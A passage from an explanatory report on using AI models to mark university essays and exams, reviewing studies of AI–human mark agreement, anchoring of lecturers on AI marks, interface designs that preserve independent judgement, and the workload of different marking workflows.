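The most relevant evidence for lecturers is in OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, the source of the 35% to 65% agreement on the degree band quoted earlier. Its researchers had three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) mark 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. They compared the models' marks with those the universities had already awarded between 2022 and 2025, so these models could not have anchored the human markers. The table shows how closely a weighted average of the three models' marks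 matched the human marks. A rank correlation of 1 means that the AI and the human markers put the essays in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

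An average gap of 5.2 marks would not be unusual between two lecturers. But the AI's errors showed compression, meaning that AI marks were closer to the middle of the scale than human marks of the same work. On average, every model marked an essay several marks too low if a human had given it 75, and several too high if a human had given it 50. AI and human marks agreed on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. OPRAISE also scored the spread of AI marks against that of human marks, with 1 meaning equal spread. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

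The researchers tested 27 prompts per model, some of which stated the expected distribution of marks and warned the model about compression, but even the best-performing prompts did not eliminate it. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026), which appears to come from the same project, reports that compression occurred in every model, even with prompts designed to counteract it.

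In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found stronger compression when ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the 50 bioscience essays mentioned earlier under four sets of instructions. From the pattern across all the essays, they predicted that the AI would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. For individual essays, the AI's overall mark ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it.

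Some of this compression may come from errors in the human marks. When one lecturer gives an essay 80, that mark is more likely to be too generous than too harsh, so even a perfect second marker would give such essays less than 80 on average. The problem is greater for Kay and colleagues because they had only one human mark per essay and used it to choose essays across a wide range. Errors also widen the spread of human marks. Suppose the right marks for a set of essays have a standard deviation of 8, and human markers add a typical error of 6. The human marks will then have a standard deviation of 10, and software that judged every essay perfectly would get a compression score of 0.8. Human error could therefore account for a score of 0.82, but a score of 0.47 is much harder to explain this way.

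The AI marks were also at best only slightly more accurate than a very crude alternative, and sometimes less accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues on the OPRAISE team, compared the AI marks on 153 of the essays with giving every essay its university's average mark. The best combination of model and prompt reduced the typical error from 7.0 marks to 5.8 at one university, from 11.4 to 9.7 at another and from 7.0 to 6.4 at the third. The worst combinations had errors about two to four marks larger than using the average. The results for the best prompts are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same essays. The best combination also differed at each university, so a department cannot rely on a prompt that worked elsewhere.

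AI marks are not always compressed. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark short physics essays at Durham. Without marking guidance, the AI marks were more spread out than the human ones (standard deviation 11.0 against 6.1) and about 14 marks lower on average. A lecturer who saw those marks first would have a harsh anchor on most essays.

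Software may also give marks for the wrong things. OPRAISE found that AI marks tended to be higher for essays that were longer, used a wider range of words or had more complex sentences. These effects were small in the AI marks and negligible in the human marks. If the software gives a polished but ordinary essay three extra marks and the lecturer moves 40% of the way towards the software's mark, the student gains about one mark for style that the lecturer would not have rewarded.

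### Agreement is higher when answers can be checked

Yeadon and colleagues also tested other kinds of physics work. The table gives the range across individual models.

| Work | Amount | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Plots from coding exercises | 1,400 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| School and textbook questions, with the official solution | 1,151 answers | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| University exam questions, without a solution | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 |
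| Short essays, without marking guidance | 55 scripts of five essays | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The essay result reflects disagreement among the human markers as much as the AI's performance. Five experienced markers read the same scripts, and the average rank correlation between any two of them was only 0.05, so there was no agreed order for the AI to match. The results for exam and textbook questions may be too favourable because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as an upper limit on what a department should expect with real students.

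Even when answers can be checked, software can spread a single mistake across a whole class. The average error across the five models was 13% of the available marks when the researchers supplied no solution, and 32% when they supplied a deliberately wrong one. Five answers that a human had marked as fully correct received a zero from all five models. A lecturer who uploads a solution with a wrong sign could see the same wrong mark beside every correct script.

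Studies of real handwritten exams have found close agreement between AI and official marks. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to mark 520 submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university quantum mechanics exam. The AI's total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97. At the final Olympiad stage, the AI's top five were the five students the examiners had selected. In quantum mechanics, the AI matched 34 of 40 course grades in the second round of marking, up from 26 in the first.

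The examiners released their results before the AI marked anything, so the AI could not have influenced them. However, the researchers revised the AI's instructions after studying its disagreements with the examiners, then tested the new instructions on the same scripts, which makes the second round a weaker test than the first. The software also had unusually detailed rubrics, with rules for partial credit and for errors carried forward from earlier steps. Even so, its marks for individual parts of questions matched the official ones only 70% of the time in the second round, and 56% in the experimental papers. Errors in individual parts can cancel out in a total, but each one is a separate anchor for a lecturer who checks marks part by part.

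AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, reports a correlation of 0.97 between his marks and those of Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 papers from a computer graphics exam in Saudi Arabia. The average gap was 0.85 marks out of 20. Their marks matched exactly on 99% of multiple-choice answers but only 55% of drawings.

AI marks are therefore least dependable on essays, where anchoring is also likely to be strongest.

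### How the AI's errors reach the final mark

A simple model shows what compression could do in an AI-first workflow. Its numbers are illustrative. Let H be the mark that the lecturer would have given unaided, and suppose that the software halves each essay's distance from 60:

AI mark = 60 + 0.5(H − 60)

If the lecturer is pulled 40% of the way towards the AI mark, then

final mark = 0.6H + 0.4 × AI mark

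| Unaided mark | AI mark | Final mark | Change of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 49 | 42.4 | Fail becomes a third |
| 48 | 54 | 50.4 | Third becomes a 2:2 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 64 | 62 | 63.2 | None |
| 71 | 65.5 | 68.8 | First becomes a 2:1 |
| 80 | 70 | 76 | None |

Substituting one equation into the other gives a final mark of 60 + 0.8(H − 60), so every mark moves a fifth of the way towards 60. Before rounding, an essay now needs an unaided mark of 72.5 to get a first and only 35 to pass. Moderators would probably miss such small changes, and checking the course average probably wouldn't reveal them either, because the average barely moves if it started near 60.

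The 0.5 in the model is how much the AI mark rises, on average, when the human mark rises by one, which equals the compression score multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of marks. Multiplying OPRAISE's figures gives roughly 0.3 for Gemini at Cambridge and 0.4 for Claude at Nottingham, so 0.5 is not a harsh assumption. Real AI marks also scatter widely around their average. At the extreme that Kay and colleagues found, with the AI mark 24 below the human one, a 40% pull would lower the student's mark by almost ten.

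The lecturer's unaided mark counts as correct in the table, but it may be wrong. Suppose she has a typical error of 6, and the correct marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 8. Moving all her marks a fifth of the way towards 60 would reduce her typical error to about 5.1, because her highest marks are more often too high than too low. So even a compressed AI mark can make marking more accurate.

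But the department could get the same improvement without AI, by using a spreadsheet to move every mark a fifth of the way towards 60. The essays would stay in the same order, so this would not help a student whose good essay the lecturer had ranked below a weaker one. It would also make her marks less accurate for essays truly worth more than 78 or less than 42. An AI mark helps to judge an individual essay only if it contains information about that essay that the lecturer's own mark lacks.

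### The case for showing lecturers the AI mark

Students' marks already depend on who reads their work. In the Durham study, two human markers differed by an average of 6.8 marks on the same essay. Suppose one lecturer would give an essay 58 and another would give it 68. If both first see an AI mark of 63 and move 40% of the way towards it, they give 60 and 66. The gap falls from ten marks to six, so the student's result depends less on which lecturer marks her essay.

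A shared reference could also bring unusually harsh or generous marks closer to those of other lecturers. A lecturer who normally marks five below her colleagues would end up three below them if everyone moved 40% of the way towards the same AI marks. Departments already try to do this with standardisation meetings and sample scripts, but those provide only a few common reference points, whereas software can provide one for every essay.

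Recent models may be good enough to serve as that reference for some essays. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) compares AI marks on school English essays with two examiners' marks, and finds that the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than those in the OPRAISE study. But the English results come from only eight questions.

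Agreeing closely with each examiner also does not show that the software marks essays better than they do. If the examiners give an essay 58 and 66 and the software gives it 62, the software is four marks from each examiner, while they are eight marks apart. Software that tends to give marks near the middle of the plausible range will often do well on this comparison. That tendency makes it useful for reducing differences between markers, but less useful for identifying an exceptional essay.

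The strongest argument for showing lecturers the AI mark is that it can improve their own marks even when it is less accurate than theirs, as the earlier formula for combining the two showed. The trainee teachers in the study by Xiao and colleagues also marked more accurately after seeing AI scores. A department that never uses AI marks may be missing this improvement, particularly if its markers are inexperienced.

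### What is lost when every marker sees the same number

Independent marks are valuable because their errors partly cancel. If two markers each have a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + r) / 2)

If two independent markers each have a typical error of 6 marks, the average of their marks has a typical error of 4.2. If their errors correlate at 0.6, that figure is 5.4, so the department still pays for a second marker but gets only about a third of the improvement that an independent one would bring.

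Seeing the same AI mark creates this kind of correlation because each lecturer's final mark then contains part of the software's error. The AI mark may still make both lecturers more accurate, so showing it is not necessarily a mistake. The next table compares three ways to use two lecturers, each with a typical error of 6. It assumes that neither the lecturers nor the software is too harsh or generous on average, and that their errors are unrelated before the lecturers see the AI mark.

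| Procedure | Typical error if the AI's is 8 | Typical error if the AI's is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average two lecturers who never see the AI mark | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average two lecturers who each moved 40% towards the AI mark | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Have both lecturers mark blind, then combine all three marks with the best weights | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Showing the AI mark to both lecturers is slightly better than not using it at all with the more accurate software, but clearly worse with the less accurate software. In both cases, keeping the three judgements separate until the end gives the best result. The department can then decide how much weight to give the AI mark, and change it if the software turns out to be less accurate than expected.

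Shared errors also fail to cancel out over a degree. A student's degree might depend on 16 equally weighted modules, each marked by a different lecturer with a typical error of 5 marks. Those errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1.25 in her average. But if every lecturer sees an AI mark that is 4 too low and moves 40% of the way towards it, each module mark falls by 1.6, and so does her average. A department can correct for known harshness, but it would have to check again whenever the supplier changed the model. In the GCSE study, Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most neutral models on English essays and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest, although the same company makes both.

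Adding more AI systems does little to restore independence. In the OPRAISE study, the three models agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers. The models' marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), although all three chose the same degree band for only 56% of essays. If three systems each have a typical error of 8 and their errors correlate at 0.9, averaging their marks reduces the error only to 7.7, compared with 4.6 if their errors were unrelated. A lecturer who sees AI marks of 61, 62 and 62 may therefore feel that three markers have confirmed the result, although the second and third marks add little information to the first.

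### Why consistent marks can still be wrong

Marks are consistent if the same essay gets similar marks each time, and accurate if those marks are right. A marker who gave every essay 62 would be perfectly consistent but would tell students nothing about their work. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that the models' marks agreed with each other most at the university where they were least accurate against human markers, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

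The Durham essays show that a tool can look more accurate without getting better at judging. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models five sample scripts with their human marks, the average gap between the combined AI mark and the average human mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2. That is smaller than the 6.8-mark gap between the human markers, but the rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.03. The models had learned roughly what marks the department gives, but had not become any better at telling which essays deserved higher ones.

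The comparison with 6.8 is also unfair to the humans, because 6.8 is the gap between two individual markers, while the AI's 3.2 is its distance from the average of five. When five markers barely agree on the order of the scripts, averaging cancels out much of their disagreement, so the average varies little between scripts. Giving every script 66 would probably have come at least as close to that average as the AI did.

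The same thing could happen to lecturers who see AI marks first. The department would have fewer disagreements to resolve. But as with the experienced teachers in Xiao and colleagues' study, closer agreement would not show whether the AI mark had corrected the lecturers' individual errors or drawn them all towards the same mistake.

### Why approval rates cannot show that the AI is accurate

A university that has used AI-first marking for a year may find that lecturers changed few of the AI marks and that their final marks were close to the software's. Neither finding shows that the software is accurate, because the lecturers had seen its marks before they gave their own.

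Suppose the average gap between AI marks and unaided lecturers' marks is 5.2, as it was at Cambridge and Nottingham. If lecturers see the AI mark first and move 40% of the way towards it, the recorded gap falls to 3.1. If they move two thirds of the way, it falls to 1.7. The software appears more accurate the more it influences lecturers, even though it has not improved.

Override rates have the same weakness. Suppose software gives every essay 62 without reading it. The lecturers' unaided marks average 62 with a standard deviation of 7, and they approve any AI mark within four points of their own. If seeing the 62 first did not influence them, they would approve about 43% of the AI marks. If it moved their own marks 40% of the way towards 62, they would approve about 66%. The university might then conclude that its lecturers endorsed two thirds of the software's judgements, even though the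 software had not read any of the essays. The approval rate would be higher still if the lecturers were hurried.

Experiments on labelling text have found this effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled transcripts with or without suggestions from a language model. Their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks. On some labels, the model's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher when the researchers evaluated it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions rather than labels from unaided people. The suggestions made the crowdworkers more confident but not faster. Labelling is different from marking, but a university that tests software against marks its lecturers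 have already adjusted towards the software's would also overestimate its accuracy.

Blind marking can also give distorted results if people compare the marks and revise them before calculating the agreement. AlGhamdi marked his students' papers without seeing the AI's grades, then compared the two sets and re-examined the differences. On the 20 papers used to measure agreement, he raised eight of his own grades to match the AI's, revised three others for a separate reason and corrected seven of the AI's. He then calculated the agreement from the revised grades, which made the AI look more accurate than it was because some of its mistakes had already been corrected. For another 15 papers, he left all the grades as they were, and the average gap was 1.45 marks, compared with 0.85 for the first 20. Those were different papers, so the revisions may explain only part of the difference. Correcting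 mistakes was fair to the students, and AlGhamdi documents every change.

One alternative is to compare AI marks with something the software could not have influenced. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned short answers from 271 American students to be marked by either an instructor or GPT-4. They tested how well each set of marks matched the students' results on other questions. They found no significant difference overall between the instructors and the AI, although the AI did worse in two classes and better in one.

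They also counted requests for a regrade, which were slightly more common for answers marked by a human. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because students asked for a regrade on only 1.4% of answers and none complained that a mark was too high. If software pulls marks towards the middle, students who passed but deserved to fail have no reason to report the error. A department can check for marks that are too high or too low by having lecturers mark a sample of essays without seeing the AI marks, then comparing the two sets before anyone revises them.

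## How can a marking interface keep the lecturer's judgement independent?

A lecturer using Canvas can click for the AI's ratings before she has read the essay. Small changes to the interface could hide the AI mark until she has decided on her own. Other designs show some of the AI's output and try to weaken its influence, but the evidence for these is more mixed. Nearly all the experiments used online volunteers, though one important study observed university teaching assistants at work.

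### Locking a provisional mark

This design adds a lock to the mark-first workflow. The AI's mark, scores and comments stay hidden until the lecturer saves a provisional mark, which she can't alter afterwards. Because she chooses that mark before seeing any number from the AI, the design should work whichever explanation of anchoring is right.

The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The paper studied cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick acceptance of a suggestion so that they think about the problem themselves. Its 199 online volunteers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first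 and could then revise, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, or they waited 30 seconds for it.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, those people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

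The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking a button. Canvas's button may therefore already offer some protection against anchoring, if lecturers read the essay before they use it.

Volunteers found the forcing designs more complex. People also tended to give lower ratings for trust and preference when they had done better on the meals the AI got wrong, so a department shouldn't choose between interfaces by asking lecturers which they like best. The forcing designs gave more benefit to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got the answer fully right, including the best replacement, 11% of the time, up from 2%, while the others went from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace.

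Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. The psychiatric task is closer to essay marking than the meal task is, because people had to weigh uncertain evidence and could not look up the answer, so its result is a good reason to test a locked mark on real markers before assuming it works.

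The lock can also fail in ordinary use. A lecturer in a hurry can type 60 for every essay to open the AI panel. The university would then have provisional marks that look like independent judgements, although she saw the AI's mark before judging each essay. It could detect this by checking for long runs of identical provisional marks saved within seconds of opening each essay.

If the AI mark appears after each essay, even a careful lecturer may absorb the software's standard. By the time she opens the fifty-first essay, she has seen 50 AI marks, and her own provisional marks may no longer be independent of them. The software could avoid this by revealing no AI marks until she has marked the whole batch, though she would then have to return to essays she read days earlier.

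### Adding delay or effort to approval

A marking screen can show the AI mark but disable the approve button for a while. The delay is meant to give lecturers more time to adjust, based on the theory that people stop adjusting too soon. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested delays with 47 online volunteers, who predicted whether students would pass a class from facts such as past failures and weekly study time. The volunteers saw an AI prediction in each case and had to wait 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds before moving on. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. The volunteers rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

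The difference is large, but the evidence for it is thin because the 95% confidence interval for the trend only just excludes zero. In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and her co-authors gave some volunteers more time for predictions in which the AI had low confidence. The table shows how often people were right when one of these low-confidence predictions was wrong.

| Condition | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
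|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds for these cases | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds and a label saying that its confidence was low | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference in this experiment. Time and a label together helped, but it can't show how much the label would have helped by itself. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the people who worked without AI. Röseler and colleagues also found that a time limit had no effect on numerical estimates, which resemble marks out of 100 more than a pass/fail choice does. A compulsory wait is therefore a weak substitute for hiding the mark, and a lecturer may not spend the wait thinking about the student's work.

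The interface could also require lecturers to give a reason whether they accept the AI mark or change it. In most software, accepting a mark takes one click, while changing it means editing scores and rewriting comments. Requiring a sentence in both cases reduces this difference in effort and discourages automation bias. If each reason took 30 seconds to write, this would add two and a half hours to a batch of 300 essays.

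Nobody appears to have tested this on markers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the nearest evidence, found that making people consider the AI's advice closely when their trust in it was high improved both their reliance on it and their final accuracy. But asking for a reason could backfire in marking. A lecturer who has to justify a 58 will look for weaknesses that fit a 58, and according to one theory, this kind of selective search causes anchoring. Asking for the best argument for a higher mark and the best argument for a lower one would be safer. After marking many essays, though, she may still paste in the AI's own rationale.

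### Comments and highlights without a number

A screen can also remove the most obvious anchor by leaving out the number and showing only comments on each criterion, or by highlighting the passages relevant to it. FeedbackWriter, the tool in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, partly follows this design. Eleven teaching assistants used it in an introductory economics course with 354 students at the University of Michigan. For each of about 35 rubric items, it highlights the relevant sentences, labels the item as satisfied or missing, and drafts a comment. The boxes for the score and the final comment start empty, so the teaching assistant must fill them in or choose to insert a suggestion.

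The teaching assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements on rubric items and reversed the rest. AI suggestions were the source of 51.3% of the comments they sent to students. Students who received this feedback revised their essays more successfully, according to an AI scorer, than students whose teaching assistants had worked without AI. The assistants who used AI also scored more consistently with one another, but they saved no time.

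These figures describe how much the assistants used the AI, but they can't show whether it anchored them, because an assistant who kept the AI's judgement may have reached the same one independently. In interviews, the assistants said they judged each item before checking the AI's view, but the labels were already on the screen and nobody recorded what the assistants thought before they looked. A separate expert assessed 60 of the essays by hand, and the AI agreed with the expert on 84.6% of items. The assistants agreed with the AI slightly more often, which might reflect its influence but could as easily reflect ordinary differences between markers.

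On first drafts, the assistants reversed about 13% of judgements in the first assignment and 2% in the second. The researchers credit clearer rubrics, which is plausible, but different assistants used the AI version in each assignment. A department that saw a similar fall in reversals would need some blind marking to tell whether the software had improved or the markers had become less critical.

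Mistakes were also easier to catch when the AI wrongly labelled an item as missing, because the assistants could find the passage and correct the label. They had less reason to look again when it wrongly labelled an item as satisfied, which explains why several preferred strict software. That preference makes sense for comments on a draft, but strict labels could pull marks down in final marking.

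FeedbackWriter also shows why leaving the score box empty may not keep the score independent. All the assistants used the "satisfied" and "missing" labels to work out scores, so anyone who knew the weight of each item could add up the AI's implied mark. Essay comments can also reveal a mark, because university criteria attach words such as "competent" or "excellent" to particular bands. A lecturer who reads "competent but largely descriptive" will probably think of a 2:2 or a low 2:1.

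Comments can steer the lecturer even when they contain no such words. If the software lists three weaknesses and one strength, she is likely to reread the passages with the weaknesses. Highlights without comments are more neutral, but she may still pay less attention to a good argument in a paragraph that the software didn't highlight. Showing comments without a mark therefore keeps her from anchoring on a number, but she may still search the work selectively.

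How much the AI's comments sway a lecturer probably depends on how easily she can check them. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a comment about a wrong sign in the third line of a calculation takes less effort than marking the calculation herself, but checking a comment that an essay "lacks critical depth" means reading the whole essay with that question in mind.

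The AI's comments might help if they gave both the case for a higher mark and the case for a lower one. In *Adjust for Trust*, people made better decisions when the AI argued for or against its own answer depending on how much they trusted it. But it is simpler to hide both the comments and the AI's mark until the lecturer has saved her provisional mark. She can then use the comments to write feedback, a task for which the Michigan study found a benefit.

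### Showing a range or a confidence level

Some software could show a range such as "55 to 61" instead of a single mark of 58, or add a label such as "low confidence". Either would indicate how reliable the mark is as evidence. If the lecturer anchors because she overestimates the software's accuracy, this extra information should help.

A range that reflects the AI's actual error would often be too wide to use. If the AI's typical error is 8 marks, as in the earlier illustrations, a range that contains the right mark 95% of the time runs from about 42 to 74 around a mark of 58, which covers a third to a first. A narrower range looks more helpful but overstates the AI's accuracy, and its middle and edges can act as anchors. A lecturer who would have given 64 might settle on 61 because it is the highest mark in the range.

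Confidence labels have had little effect in most tests. In a study by Buçinca and her co-authors, a group told when the AI was uncertain did not perform significantly differently from a group that saw only the explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty. The experienced teachers in the study by Xiao and colleagues valued the AI's confidence scores highly, but the study had no comparison group without the scores.

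Software can also use its confidence in a mark to select work for a person to mark, without showing that confidence to anyone. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes this approach in the state's school tests in reading and language arts. An automated system scores the answers, and those it scores with low confidence go to human scorers. The agency reports that the system performed poorly on those answers, which suggests that it was sending the right ones to humans. However, a person may never see answers that the system scores confidently but wrongly, so the method is unsuitable as the only check on university essays.

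### Parallel blind marking

In parallel blind marking, the interface shows the first lecturer no AI output before her mark is compared with the software's. If the two marks differ by more than the discrepancy threshold, another lecturer (the third marker, if the software counts as the second) marks a clean copy.

The design removes the anchor completely for both lecturers and prevents them from approving an AI mark without reading the essay. But a large gap between the AI's mark and the lecturer's is an unreliable sign that the lecturer has made a mistake. Suppose the AI's typical error is 8 marks and the threshold is also 8. If the lecturer marks an essay 12 marks too low, the comparison detects the mistake about 70% of the time, but it also flags about a third of the essays that she marked exactly right. If she and the AI both overrate a fluent essay, the comparison doesn't flag it.

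Lecturers may also change their marks to avoid flags. Because AI marks tend to bunch towards the middle, a lecturer who dislikes disputes will soon learn that a 62 is less likely to be flagged than a 78. She would then mark closer to the AI without ever seeing its marks. A department can reduce this temptation by not using flags to measure a lecturer's performance.

A department must also keep the lecturer's mark from the software. Earlier scores can reach a model as metadata (information attached to the text it judges), as they did in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, so the mark should not appear in the file's name, margins or submission record.

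Testing organisations similarly use an automated score to check a human one. If the two are close, the human score stands; otherwise, a second person scores the work. The automated score never counts towards the result. In contributory scoring, by contrast, the result combines the human and automated scores, so the software's errors directly affect the student's result.

ETS, a large American testing organisation, says automation is appealing because human scoring is expensive, takes a lot of organising and depends on imperfect judgement. In 2012, three of its researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, set out guidelines for using automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They recommend that, as well as checking agreement with human scorers, an organisation should check that the software suits the purpose of the test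 and that its scores relate sensibly to other measures of the same ability, hold up across different questions and treat groups of candidates fairly.

A university would find these checks harder. A testing organisation can study how software performs on a question type that many thousands of people answer. A lecturer may set a new essay question each year for 60 students, and software that marked last year's question well may not do so with this year's.

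British institutions have begun to try parallel marking. Jisc ran a year-long pilot of Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic with staff and students from 38 colleges and universities, according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a second strand, which covered general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* reports that some universities tried the tools on past students' work. This is a sensible way to start, since no current student's mark depends on the result.

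Jisc found that keeping a human in the loop was hard to maintain, and that parallel marking was one way to do it more effectively. It considered feedback on practice work the most effective and lowest-risk use of AI. Participants also got more accurate and consistent results when they wrote out their expectations clearly beforehand, which matches the Michigan researchers' experience with rubrics. Practitioners found parallel marking useful, but the announcement contains no figures on marks, so it is not evidence that their marks became more independent or accurate.

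### What would this cost for 300 essays?

Consider a department with 300 essays to mark. The calculation below compares ordinary marking, two kinds of AI-first marking, mark-first marking and parallel blind marking. It uses these inputs:

- Reading an essay and deciding on a mark takes 13 minutes. The expert in the Michigan study spent just over 13 hours on 60 essays, though on a different kind of task.
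- Writing feedback takes 7 minutes without AI and 4 minutes when editing an AI draft (both assumed).
- A lecturer who skims because she has an AI mark spends 6 minutes reading and deciding (assumed).
- Two lecturers who disagree spend 5 minutes each settling the mark (assumed).
- Setting up and learning the software takes 6 hours (assumed). Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot early stage reflections* (2025) reports that participants noticed this effort but doesn't put a figure on it.

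The department must also predict how many essays will exceed its threshold. Average gaps in the OPRAISE study ranged from 5.2 to 8.3 marks. If we also assume that the gaps follow a normal curve centred on zero, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Threshold | Essays sent on, average gap 5.2 | Essays sent on, average gap 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 marks | 133 | 189 |
| More than 8 marks | 66 | 133 |
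| More than 10 marks | 37 | 101 |

A department could instead send on every essay that the lecturer and the software put in different degree bands. AlGhamdi argues that students near grade boundaries need human judgement most, because disagreements between AI and human markers affect them most. But at the 35% to 63% agreement found in the OPRAISE study, the department would send on between 111 and 195 of the 300 essays. For many of these, the two marks would be only a point or two apart.

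The next table uses a threshold of 8 and an average gap of 5.2. It leaves out moderation.

| Workflow | How the time is spent | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first, skimming | 300 × 10 minutes, plus set-up | 56 |
| AI-first, full reading | 300 × 17 minutes, plus set-up | 91 |
| Mark-first, with the lecturer spending 5 minutes on each of the 66 large gaps | 300 × 17 minutes, 66 × 5 minutes, plus set-up | 97 |
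| Ordinary marking by one lecturer | 300 × 20 minutes | 100 |
| Parallel blind marking | 300 × 17 minutes, 66 × 23 minutes, plus set-up | 116 |
| Blind marking by two lecturers | 300 × 33 minutes, 104 × 10 minutes | 182 |

The last row shows that 104 essays would be left to discuss if two lecturers differed by 6.8 marks on average, as the Durham physics markers did.

Only skimming saves a lot of time. If lecturers read every essay properly, the AI-first workflow saves nine hours compared with ordinary marking, and that saving depends entirely on the assumption that AI drafts speed up feedback. The Michigan assistants saved no time. If lecturers don't either, every workflow with AI takes 15 hours longer than the table shows, and AI-first marking with full reading takes 106 hours.

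Parallel blind marking takes 16 hours more than ordinary marking in this example, but much less time than having two lecturers mark everything. With an average gap of 8.3, it would take 142 hours. The mark-first workflow takes the least time of those that protect the first judgement, only six hours more than careful AI-first marking. But it depends on the lecturer being willing to reconsider her own mark, and people often aren't. A department might use it for most essays and save the third marker for dissertations or other work that counts heavily towards the degree.

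### Planting wrong AI marks

A department that shows lecturers the AI mark first can at least test whether they notice mistakes, by having the software mix in a few scripts with deliberately wrong AI marks. These scripts look the same on screen as the others. The test doesn't reduce anchoring directly, but lecturers who know that some marks are false may check more carefully.

Rastogi and her co-authors used the same method when they reversed eight AI predictions. They limited the number because too many obvious errors would have destroyed people's trust in the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a similar test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

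| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A real tool may make fewer or different errors, so these figures don't predict what would happen in ordinary practice.

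The safest material for testing whether a false AI mark sways lecturers is old work on which several lecturers have already agreed a mark. Suppose the agreed mark is 64 and the screen shows 54. A lecturer who submits exactly 54 may not have checked it. If lecturers give 60 on average, the false mark has probably pulled them about 40% of the way from 64 to 54. Using old work can't harm current students, but the scripts need to fit the assignment well enough to pass unnoticed.

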